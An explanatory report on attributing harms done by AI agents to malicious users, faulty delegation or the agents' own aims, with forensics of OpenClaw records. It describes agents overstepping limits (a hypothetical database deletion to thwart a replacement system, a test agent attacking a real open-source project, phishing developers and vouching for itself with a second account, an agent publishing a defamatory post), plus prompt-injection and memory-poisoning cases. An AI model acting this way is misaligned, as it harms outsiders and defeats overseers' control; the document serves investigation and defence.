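# Finding the source of harm done by an AI agent: malicious users, flawed instructions or the agent's own aims

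## What are the three explanations for a harm done by an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which returns text for a person to use as they choose, an agent runs commands, edits files and sends messages itself, and the result of each step shapes the next. Some agents have broken into the systems of outsiders who had nothing to do with the task. Attribution is a reasoned finding, made afterward, about which source or sources produced such a harm. A person may have wanted the harm, the instructions or permissions may have been bad even though nobody wanted it, or the agent may have pursued a goal that no one had given it.

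The Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, describes an agent as having four parts: inputs (the user's words, the operating context and configuration settings), measurable goals, a statistical model that picks the actions, and privileges to carry them out. Some agents can also start other agents to handle parts of a job. The Centre says the system identifies its goals from the user's directions, for instance "minimise downtime for this server". The agent therefore has to interpret what the person wants, and things can go wrong at that step, before it takes any action.

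The developer of an AI agent is the company that trained the model. The operator is whoever deploys and configures the agent, which includes granting its permissions and writing its standing instructions, the text it receives on every run. The user gives the agent its task. One party may fill several roles, and a developer testing its own model often fills all three. A tool call is an action the agent takes on the outside world, such as running a command. The transcript is the stored record of one run. It contains the messages, the tool calls and their results, and sometimes the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while reasoning, before it acts or answers.

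### One deleted database

Suppose a company gives its staff an agent with access to internal systems, including a customer database that the sales, support and billing teams share. The agent issues a command that deletes the database, and the only backup is months old. The log would contain the same command whether the cause was a malicious user, flawed instructions or the agent's own aims.

In one version, a sales manager who is leaving for a competitor on Friday falsely tells the agent that the data has moved to a new system and asks it to delete the old copy. This is malicious use, because a person directing the agent wanted the harm or something like it. It would still be malicious use if the manager meant to wipe only the sales team's accounts but caused the company to lose everything. The message does not look hostile. The request is malicious because of what the manager knew, which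 the agent's log does not record.

In another version, an analyst types "clean up the old data" and goes to lunch. The agent finds a database with "2022" in its name whose structure hasn't changed in three years, and deletes it. The analyst meant a folder of stale exports. This is faulty delegation, in which nobody wanted the harm and it resulted from instructions, permissions or settings that were vague, incomplete or wrong. The analyst's wording is the obvious possible cause, but the operator had also given an agent that runs errands for one analyst permission to delete a database that three departments depend on.

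Delegation can be faulty even when the instructions are clearly worded, because the setup around them can be wrong. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test of an OpenAI model in an environment from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The instructions clearly stated that the model had no internet access, but it did. The target's fictional name happened to match a real domain, and the model exploited the real site as if it were part of the exercise.

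In the remaining version, a support clerk asks for a summary of the quarter's complaints. The agent writes it and then deletes the database. Nothing in the request, the standing instructions or the material the agent read calls for the deletion. The agent's chain of thought mentions that a rival system is due to replace it next month and would need the customer records. An agent's own aim is an end it pursued that cannot be derived from any person's instructions, and staying in service would be an example. This is hard to establish because investigators have to go through everything that anyone told the agent and find no source for the aim. They also have to rule out a mistake, such as a command that named the wrong database.

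### The outsider who hijacks the agent

Suppose instead that the clerk made the same request, but a stranger had planted a line of text in one of the complaints ordering any AI system that read it to delete the customer records. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted in material it reads. It works because language models do not separate instructions from other data, according to a Center for Internet Security report described in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). The report distinguishes this indirect kind from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker interacts with the model and tries to override its safeguards. A direct attacker may be the user, in which case the attack is ordinary malicious use.

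In an indirect injection, someone other than the user wants the harm done and briefly directs the agent, while the user is innocent. The harm can also look as if it came from the agent's own aims. In July 2025 an update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, introduced a prompt that told the agent to delete files, terminate cloud servers and remove cloud data. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, issued a patch two days later. A programmer who lost files that way would have seen an innocent request followed by a destructive command, with no visible reason for the command. Help Net Security also relays a warning that planted text can be stored in an agent's database and persist across sessions. An investigator who reads only the run that did the damage may then find the instruction but not who planted it.

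### Unapproved means and unapproved ends

In another version of the database case, the user has asked the agent to cut storage costs by a third before the end of the month, and the standing instructions forbid any change to live customer data. The agent deletes the database and reports the saving. It has used an unapproved means, which is a forbidden or unforeseen step towards a goal that somebody set. The user never wanted the deletion, but it served the user's target, whereas the agent that aimed to stay in service was pursuing a goal that nobody had set.

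The distinction matters in practice when an agent's conduct seems plainly sinister. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran an agent that used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agent full internet access and disabled its cyber safeguards. The agent opened accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and submitted malicious code to a real project called myNetwork. After a student warned the project's maintainer, the agent altered the code, argued with the student, and used a second account to vouch for the first. It also sent phishing emails to two developers.

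The institute's report traces this attack to the assigned task, although on its own it looks like the work of a criminal with a private agenda. The targeted developer's email address used a domain that the agent had already come across in its sandbox's network records, and the agent wrongly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a machine on the practice range. It was pursuing the institute's goal, and a factual mistake led it to attack strangers. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, describes the pattern as an approved objective pursued by an unapproved route. It reports unauthorised activity in 10 of the 122 runs, with 19 related actions, but warns against reading this as a failure rate for products on sale, since the testers had removed some safeguards on purpose. OpenAI gave a similar explanation of its agents' attack on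 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the same month. Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor’s Test Just Broke Containment* (2026) quotes its description of the models as "hyper-focused" on a narrow goal.

One way to tell flawed instructions from an agent's own aims is to ask whether the harmful action would still serve a purpose without the task. Deleting a database to save storage has no point if nobody wants savings, but deleting it to deprive a rival system of data still does. An agent may also collect passwords or hide its traces because the task is hard and these steps help. If it does so in runs where they help with nothing anyone asked for, the case that it has its own aim is much stronger.

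The test is less clear when people disagree about what the approved end was. If an agent cheats on an exam to score well, one investigator may reason that the testers asked for a high score, so the cheating was an unapproved means. Another, reading the same transcript, may reason that the testers wanted to learn how capable the agent was, which cheating defeats, and conclude that the agent wanted the score for its own sake. The second conclusion is stronger because it implies that the agent would chase a score even where a user had plainly said that scores did not matter. Investigators could check that with a rerun, which repeats the agent's situation with one element changed. Without one, the more modest finding of unapproved means is safer.

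The line between faulty delegation and the agent's own aims can also be unclear. If nobody had thought to forbid the deletion, the storage case could equally count as faulty delegation, because the instructions were incomplete. How much of the fault lies with the instructions then depends on whether a reasonable operator should have foreseen the deletion.

### What each finding changes

If the sales manager wanted the database deleted, the company pursues the manager through dismissal, a lawsuit or the police. Rewriting the agent's instructions would do little to stop another manager with a grudge and a plausible story, although requiring a second person to confirm large deletions might help. If a stranger planted the order, the culprit is outside the company, and the urgent work is to find the planted text, delete it from every data store the agent reads, and block the route it came in by.

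If the analyst's phrase caused the harm, the remedy is clearer instructions and narrower permissions. Punishing the analyst or retraining the model would not address the cause, because another capable agent given the same request and access might well have done the same.

If the agent used unapproved means, it needs tighter controls and the developer has work to do as well, since an agent that breaks one rule to meet a storage target may break a different one to meet a sales target. The most serious finding is that the agent pursued an aim of its own, because every other operator running the model may be exposed to the same behaviour, and the developer has to correct the model or withdraw it. Wrongly blaming the analyst leaves a dangerous model in use elsewhere, while wrongly blaming the model lets the manager who was responsible start the new job on Monday.

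### How American agencies draw the lines

On 16 October 2026 three American agencies, NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (the National Security Agency), published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Their central term is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", but the phrase does not imply superhuman ability here. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directs agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

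According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that undermine the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for defining the intended task or securing human oversight. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives nearly the same wording. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to act. Actions caused by prompt injection or an intentionally planted backdoor therefore count as instructed and are not control incidents. An event that falls short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one is a "near-miss".

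This definition centres on the agent's departure from its mandate and leaves the motive open, so it covers both an agent with an aim of its own and one that took a forbidden shortcut to an approved goal. The agencies do want the motive investigated, since they ask that voluntary reports concentrate on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them. The reported wording names the operator and the adversary but has no clear place for an ordinary user who is neither, such as a customer who gives a vague order to somebody else's agent. This gap matters little in a laboratory, where the operator usually sets the task as well, but it would matter a good deal if courts or insurers adopted the definition for everyday products.

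NIST had drawn a different line five months earlier. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop on 14 May, proposed two categories. In an "AI cybersecurity incident" the AI system is the object of an attack, as in model theft, data poisoning or prompt injection. In an "AI-induced incident" the system is the subject, and its use or malfunction causes the harm. Malicious use belongs to this second category, next to hallucinations and reward hacking, in which a system earns its score without doing the intended job. On a plain reading the two schemes sort the deleted database like this:

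| What lay behind the deletion | NIST's working split, May 2026 | "SI control incident", October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A departing manager's order | AI-induced incident (misuse) | No, someone directed it |
| "Clean up the old data" | AI-induced incident | Unclear: did the phrase direct the deletion? |
| Text planted by a stranger | AI cybersecurity incident | No, injected acts count as instructed |
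| A forbidden shortcut to a cost target | AI-induced incident (malfunction) | Yes |
| The agent's own aim | AI-induced incident (malfunction) | Yes |

The May split is the less useful of the two for attribution, because it puts the manager and the self-preserving agent in one category. NIST devised it to decide what guidance to write, and it suits that purpose. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is now considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents, a possible Part B on misuse and malfunction, and a separate document for agents that act outside their task.

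Other schemes use different categories. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), slides from an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, divides incidents into intentional and unintentional ones. It lists both "unauthorized decisions" and "user error" as unintentional, so it groups the agent's own aim with the analyst's bad phrasing. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. That definition does not depend on who instructed what, and the loss of a customer database would probably be too small to meet it.

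In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the October definition leaves out hijacked agents, and that the document names only organisations that train, test or deploy agents as its audience. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October involved an outside party, and none of those victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. This is a fair complaint about the scope of the guidance, but a weaker one about the definition, since a hijacked agent calls for a different investigation.

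The other, more fundamental objection comes from an expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, who argues that the line between instructed and uninstructed acts is hard to apply in practice because the agent's intent is usually unknown when the incident happens. BleepingComputer published the article under BeyondTrust's sponsorship, and Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises it in Arabic. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in the argument, but the point holds for the first hours of any case. Investigators can't classify the deleted database as a control incident until they have ruled out the manager and the stranger, and at that stage they have an identity, its permissions and a log of actions to work from.

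## Which records show what an agent did, and on whose word?

Investigators who start with an identity, its permissions and a log of actions can sometimes find much more, depending on what the agent's software saved as it ran. The most detailed account of such traces is *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), which examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers. It describes the central question as what the agent did compared with what the user "requested, knew, or intended".

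OpenClaw's main program, the gateway, runs all the time and takes messages from Telegram, WhatsApp and similar apps. It passes them to a language model such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which runs on the model developer's servers. If the model replies with a tool call, the gateway carries it out on the owner's machine and sends the result back to the model. The owner's disk therefore holds good evidence of which commands ran, but much weaker evidence of how the model arrived at them.

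### Comparing the disk before and after each action

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and saved a complete copy of its disk. They then did one thing at a time, such as setting up the agent, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events or having it start sub-agents, and saved another copy after each step. A program compared each copy with the previous one and listed every file that had been created, deleted or renamed, or whose contents or timestamp had changed. The researchers filtered out the changes that the operating system makes on its own and checked the contents of the remaining files against what they had typed.

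That last check matters most because these researchers knew what the user had typed, which investigators of a real incident don't, so they could confirm which file records which kind of event. They had also read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. An investigator can now look in the same places on an affected machine without repeating the experiment.

The catalogue covers one release of the program on one operating system, Debian Linux, and the code was changing quickly while the researchers worked. They examined only files on disk, not memory or network traffic, and did not test how long the traces survive. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) regard the catalogue as a valuable case study that cannot show the whole field of AI forensics.

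### Five kinds of evidence

Gruber and Hilgert sort what they found into five kinds, which they nickname the agent's brain, DNA, memory, ears and mouth, and hands. The right-hand column of this table shows where the content came from, because a record's weight as evidence depends on who or what produced it.

| Kind of evidence | What OpenClaw keeps | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Text the model wrote before acting, and which model it was | The model, though its developer may release only a summary |
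| Configuration | Settings, permissions, persona and rules files, older copies of the settings | The owner, the setup program and at times the agent |
| Memory | Daily notes, a file of long-term facts, a profile of the user | Mostly the agent, sometimes because the user said "remember this" |
| Communication | Messages in both directions, attachments, sender details on some channels | The user, the agent and the messaging service |
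| Actions | Each tool call with its result, runs of scheduled jobs, a list of sub-agents | The model chooses the call, and OpenClaw records what happened |

The session transcript is the most informative single file, because it contains reasoning, messages and actions in order. When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and drops it from the index, so the text may still be there.

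The records of actions deserve the most trust because ordinary software writes them. The reasoning is the model's account of itself, and a memory file is often the agent's account of somebody else, which may be wrong. All these records are on a disk the owner controls, and the owner may be the suspect. OpenClaw writes a separate log that lists the same tool calls under the same identifiers. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript. An agent with enough access could also do this, a possibility that comes up again with the Hugging Face attack.

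The transcript also contains more than the user saw. With some models, including Google's, OpenClaw forwards only the final text, without the reasoning or the details of tool calls. The analyst who asked for a clean-up might have received only the word "Done", even though the customer database was named in the transcript on the same machine. To show that the analyst knew what was happening, an investigator would have to establish what appeared on the analyst's screen.

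### Tracing one deletion back to its origin

Suppose the agent that deleted the customer database was an OpenClaw installation. The examiner starts with the transcript line that contains the command, then finds the result in a later line with the same identifier. For a command-line instruction, OpenClaw may also save how long it took and its exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded. The examiner can use these records to establish that the agent issued the command and that it worked.

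The examiner then reads upwards to find what prompted the action. Gruber and Hilgert list a user message, a memory entry, a scheduled job and the agent's own earlier reasoning as possible prompts. A web page or document that the agent read could also have prompted it.

The departing sales manager's message would be easy to find. On Telegram, the saved text begins with the sender's display name, username, numeric account ID and the time. These details link the order to an account, but not to the person holding the phone. For the analyst's request to "clean up the old data", the useful evidence is the agent's reasoning between the message and the command. It may show which folders and databases the agent considered, and why it chose the one with "2022" in its name.

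A scheduled job can make an agent delete data at three in the morning, with no user message near that time. OpenClaw keeps the definitions of scheduled jobs in one file and their run history in others, and a job may run in a separate session with its own transcript. An examiner who opened only the main conversation could miss the job and conclude that the agent had acted unprompted. After finding the job, an examiner would still have to find out who set it up, perhaps weeks earlier. It could have been a user who wanted a monthly clear-out, or the agent itself.

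Text that the agent read on a web page or in a document appears in the transcript as a tool result. In the case of the planted complaint, an examiner would see the clerk's request for a summary, then the complaint containing the stranger's order, then the deletion. If the agent's reasoning after the complaint mentions the order, that is strong evidence that the order led to the deletion. If it doesn't, the timing only suggests a link, and a rerun without the planted line would be a better test.

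An examiner may have to trace an agent's memory files back to earlier sessions. OpenClaw's rules file instructs the agent to read its two most recent daily notes when a session starts, and the software adds the file of long-term facts to the system prompt. If one of these files contains the line "the 2022 database is obsolete", the examiner has to find out when the line appeared. If the agent wrote it with its own tools, the transcript of that earlier session contains the edit, and the examiner continues the search there. If a person typed it straight into the file, no transcript contains the edit.

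If none of these turns up, the deletion may have come from the agent's own reasoning, but a missing transcript or an overlooked job weakens that conclusion.

### When the "user" is another agent

OpenClaw's agent can hand part of a job to a sub-agent, a temporary helper with its own session and transcript. The parent agent's orders appear in that transcript as "role: user", the same label used for messages from a person. Suppose the support clerk's agent, asked only for a summary of complaints, had started a sub-agent and told it to delete the customer database. Anyone who read only the sub-agent's transcript would see an instruction from a user, followed by the deletion, and might well accuse the clerk.

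An examiner can correct the mistake from the parent's records. The parent's transcript contains the call that started the sub-agent, including the text of the task, and the session index may name the parent next to the child. OpenClaw also keeps a short list of sub-agent runs, but it may remove an entry as soon as the run ends, and by default it keeps none for longer than about an hour. Gruber and Hilgert found that the child's transcript often stays on the disk after its index entry has gone. That helps an examiner who knows about the labels, but the misleading file may be the one that survives.

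OpenClaw keeps a parent agent and its sub-agent on one machine, but an agent might instead call a copy of itself through an outside service. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) noted that the field lacked methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. Even where the link is clear, the examiner must still ask why the parent gave the order.

### False entries in memory

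A false entry in memory can mislead an examiner because the attack and the harm may happen in different sessions. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a help-desk agent looking into why a user called Bob can't log in. An entry in the support logs from an outside address describes Bob as a verified administrator who should receive extra privileges to test the login. The agent accepts this, changes its plan and runs the command that makes Bob an administrator. It then saves a note to its permanent memory that Bob has administrator rights, and in a later session it trusts his requests more because of the note.

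An examiner who starts from the harm in the later session finds a request from Bob and the agent's note about his status. Bob may be the attacker, or he may know nothing about the attack. The log entry that started this chain of events is in the transcript of the earlier session. If that transcript is missing, the agent's later decision looks like reasonable trust in an administrator.

Examiners also have to tell false memory entries from true ones that the agent applied in the wrong place. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned agent memory, separates treating an untrusted entry as authoritative from applying a sound rule without the conditions that limited it. For example, a manager might have said that the team could delete the 2022 files in an exports folder, and the agent might have noted only "2022 data can be deleted". The finding would then be faulty delegation or a mistake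 by the agent, not an attack, although an attacker could have planted the same words.

A sentence's effect on an agent depends on where it is stored as well as on its wording. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that update their own memory and tools, use the example "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more". On a web page this is an untrusted claim, in long-term memory it is a personal preference, and as a workflow rule it can steer many later tasks. An examiner who finds it as a workflow rule needs to know how it got there, and a trace that stops at the agent's final output does not show this.

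*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows how a planted entry can be mistaken for a fault in the model. The researchers built a team of three agents that wrote reports using a shared memory store, and planted documents that looked like official policy. These led the agents to include customer or patient numbers in reports where the rules forbade them. The researchers then took 64 planted documents that had demonstrably caused this harm and applied three published methods for finding the cause of a failure. One method identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases, another identified memory in 32 and the model in 32, and the third gave an ambiguous answer every time.

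The paper's abstract mentions only the method that blamed the model every time, which makes the failure look more uniform than it was. Still, none of the methods was reliable. The researchers warn that an operator who wrongly blames the model will retrain it and leave the planted document in memory, where it will keep doing harm.

Ahad and colleagues also argue that no examination of the model can settle such a case, because a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same session logs. That is persuasive if an examiner has only the logs and the model, but not if the examiner can also open the memory store. In 59 of 65 test cases, the main model's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. An examiner with that reasoning could have looked the document up, but the memory store kept no record of where it had come from.

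To find the source of a violation, the researchers removed entries from the store one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and reran the task until the violation stopped. This identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 attack scenarios where the test could give an answer, and it raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. In the other three attack scenarios, the model kept including patient numbers after the planted document was removed, which the researchers attributed to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the store. The researchers had planted every document themselves and worked mainly with one software framework, so the success rate may be lower in a company where nobody knows the source in advance.

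### Four possible findings

Gruber and Hilgert propose placing each action in one of four categories: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or its origin can't be determined from the evidence. The manager's order to delete the old copy is a direct instruction, and the analyst's phrase is an ambiguous one. The agent that wrote a summary and then deleted the database initiated the deletion, provided the examiner has ruled out every other source.

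This scale describes where an action came from, but the examiner still has to work out which explanation fits. A direct instruction may be the manager's lie or an honest order that turned out to be a mistake. An action the agent initiated may be a forbidden shortcut to the user's goal, or it may serve an aim that nobody set. Actions that follow injected orders don't clearly fit any category, because the orders came from neither the user nor the agent. The definition that the American agencies adopted in October 2026 handles these actions more clearly by counting them as instructed.

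Scheduled jobs are also hard to interpret. Gruber and Hilgert treat scheduled actions without a preceding user message as a sign of autonomy, but if a user asks in March for a clear-out every June, the deletion in June is still the user's idea. The examiner has to trace the job to whoever asked for it before weighing it as evidence.

They did not test whether two examiners would sort the same actions in the same way. Examiners are most likely to disagree over ambiguous instructions, because someone has to decide whether "clean up the old data" could reasonably include deleting a shared database. Given the same evidence, an examiner who thinks it could will blame the wording, and one who doesn't will blame the agent.

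### What the disk does not hold

The most important missing record is the exact text the model received. Before each reply, OpenClaw assembles this text from the standing instructions, memory files, tool descriptions and the conversation so far, but does not save it. The session index sometimes lists which files were included and how many characters each contributed, but the list may be missing or may describe only the latest state. An examiner has to rebuild the text from its parts, which may have changed since the incident. The transcript contains the agent's own edits to its files, but not the changes the owner made in a text editor.

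OpenClaw replaces older parts of long conversations with a summary to save space, and the transcript marks where this happened. If the user had written "never touch the customer database" at the start and the summary left it out, the full transcript would make the agent appear to have defied an instruction that was no longer in its context.

Other evidence disappears quickly. When OpenClaw starts up, it deletes running logs more than 24 hours old. Those logs help to expose tampering, and they also list the tools available to the model, which OpenClaw may not save anywhere else. An owner who restarts the program on Monday to investigate an incident on Friday could destroy the best evidence of what the agent was able to do that day. Older copies of the settings file last longer, and the latest one made before the incident can give an examiner a fair idea of the permissions in force at the time.

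The reasoning is incomplete for a different reason, which is that OpenClaw saves only what the model's developer sends back. The developers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send summaries, along with an encrypted version that the owner cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive, but they also cite evaluations, some by the developers themselves, in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. If the reasoning mentions a planted order, that is good evidence that the order had an effect, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that it had none.

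Reruns cannot fully fill these gaps, because identical requests can lead to different acts. When the researchers asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. They trace the variation to chance in how the model generates text, small differences in the assembled text, and outside services that respond differently each time. Settings and folder layouts were the same on every run, but the reasoning, the choice of tools and the agent's notes varied. A single rerun in which the agent leaves the database alone proves little. The investigators would need many reruns to learn how often those inputs lead to the deletion, and even then they would not know why it happened in the original run.

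OpenClaw is nevertheless one of the better-documented cases. Gruber and Hilgert compared their five kinds of evidence with the findings of an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents. That study recovered no reasoning and no structured record of tool calls. AutoGen had phased out its runtime logging, and the examiners, who used traditional methods, had not looked for such evidence. Investigators of an AutoGen agent would have had to establish from other sources that the deletion happened before asking what caused it.

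### Who keeps the rest, and for how long

Some of what is missing from the owner's disk may exist elsewhere. Staeves and colleagues note that AI systems may track what their users do, and that third parties often collect or buy the data. Investigators may therefore be able to get the data from those third parties even after one party has deleted its copy. According to Chan and colleagues, the operator can in principle see all the agent's inputs and outputs, but may choose not to store them out of respect for the user's privacy. A tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. If an outside firm hosted the customer database, its records might show the account and the delete command but not the analyst's message.

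*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what developers and operators should put in an incident report and what they should keep to give investigators on request.

| | In the incident report | Kept, and shared on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
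| The system | Exact version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings such as the random seed | Design, training and testing documents, and a list of changes in each version |
| Tools | Names, versions, what each tool allows and what access it needs | What the agent tried to do, what came back, any errors, how it gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Recording complete inputs would close the largest gap in OpenClaw's records. The information about access also matters for attribution, because the password may have come from the user or the developer, or the agent may have created its own account. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators secure access to the same model version in the same running environment to reconstruct what happened.

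Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for detailed records with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the fault after they reported it. The public advisories explain what happened but leave out the details of how and why the agent complied. Ezell and colleagues could infer that Copilot's filters had missed both the malicious input and the harmful output. They could not determine whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request, or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences.

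Complete logs raise privacy concerns because they contain whatever users typed and whatever the agent read on their behalf, including private correspondence and account details. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep logs for a limited period by default, extend that period if an investigation requires it, and store logs longer when an agent handles riskier work such as financial decisions. They point to Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies.

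Such a rule preserves evidence of malicious use better than evidence of anything else. A clumsy instruction violates no policy, so its record would expire after a month unless someone noticed the damage. Ahad and colleagues introduce their study with an example in which an attacker plants the false policy three months before anyone notices customer numbers in the board's reports. By then, a 30-day store would no longer contain the upload.

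OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce misuse among those customers. That is plausible for malicious use, but vetting customers does much less to prevent harm from ambiguous instructions or an agent's own aims. In those cases, investigators would lose the logs for little benefit.

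Privacy law and confidentiality agreements can also forbid companies from keeping or sharing records, and uncertainty about liability discourages them from writing down exactly how their products failed. Ezell and colleagues expect that investigations involving confidential data will mostly be left to bodies such as regulators, which may lack the technical expertise to analyse the data. To keep these investigations accountable, they suggest publishing part of the data or regularly reporting trends to oversight bodies. Neither measure would necessarily give a victim the transcript of the harmful run.

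## What can an injured outsider establish without the records?

The company that lost its customer database could search its own machines, but when an agent harms a stranger, whoever ran the agent has the transcript. The victim has only the damage, an account name and perhaps a network address. The victim still needs to find out whose agent it was and whether a person told it to do what it did, and answering one of these questions may not help much with the other.

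### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun sent a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, in answer to a request for a small gain in speed. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the change was clearly AI-generated and took the crustacean emoji on the account's profile as a sign that OpenClaw was involved. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, rejected the change because the project wants a human involved in every new contribution and had set that task aside for beginners. The account replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog that accused him of prejudice.

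The agent went by MJ Rathbun, and at first nobody claimed it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, Shambaugh began with two possibilities. Someone might have told the agent to write the attack, either that day or through a line in its persona file ordering it to retaliate, or the agent might have written it unprompted. OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own persona file, and the default text encourages it to have opinions and be resourceful. Shambaugh suggested that an agent with such a file, set up as a specialist in scientific code, might treat a rejection as an attack on its identity.

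Shambaugh thought it hardly mattered whether a person had ordered the attack or the agent had acted on its own, since easy, untraceable harassment is a danger either way. One reader objected that it mattered a great deal, because people who run agents benefit from blurring the line between their own bad behaviour and a machine's error. Shambaugh is right about the danger to the next victim, but the source matters for the remedy, because a person who ordered the attack could order another one from a different agent.

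### Fifty-nine hours of activity

GitHub publicly shows when an account acts. A reader, Robert Lehmann, sent Shambaugh a spreadsheet showing how to extract this record, and Shambaugh used it to plot the agent's activity. The account had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period.

Shambaugh called this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was running the account, since no person could keep typing for 59 hours. It is much weaker evidence that no person was involved, because the timeline would look the same if an operator had sent the agent one message in the eighth hour. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but he thought the pattern mostly reflected when Americans were online, because the agent was often replying to other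 people.

The agent wrote in a GitHub comment that it had received guidance not to waste effort arguing with maintainers, but only after the matplotlib incident. It also appeared to claim that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh found the comment confused and put little weight on it.

He then asked the owner to come forward with the history of the persona file. Anyone claiming to be the owner was to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sensible way to weed out impostors, although it proves only that the claimant controls the account.

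### What the operator disclosed

Someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw all of its activity. The operator's messages were short, for instance "you respond, dont ask me".

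In the statement, which Shambaugh reproduced, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. Taken literally, one clause is an admission: "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is probably missing, since the clauses on either side are denials, and Shambaugh treats the whole statement as a denial.

The operator also published the persona file. It told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God" and that it should not back down when it was right, should not let people bully it, and should champion free speech. Its only firm rule was not to be obnoxious or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get models past their safeguards, and it never told the agent to be malicious.

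He then gave odds on three explanations.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence he gave for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without an order or approval | 75% | Research and long posts produced faster than a person could manage; invented facts; machine-like prose, unlike the operator's misspelt statement; an apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | Anonymity and a half-hearted apology; six days of silence; the ability to message the agent throughout the 59 hours; publicity as a possible motive |
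| A person wrote it while posing as an agent, or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

Most of the evidence in the first row points to an agent rather than a human author, which counts against the third explanation. This evidence doesn't separate the first explanation from the second, because an agent following an order would have worked just as fast and written in the same style. The apology and the lack of further attacks are relevant to that choice. Shambaugh argues that they don't fit a troll, but an operator who ordered the attack and then got scared would have behaved much the same way. He also counts the operator's coming forward in favour of the first explanation, and the delay and anonymity in favour of the second. The gap between 75% and 20% therefore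 depends a good deal on the operator's word and on Shambaugh's sense of how trolls behave.

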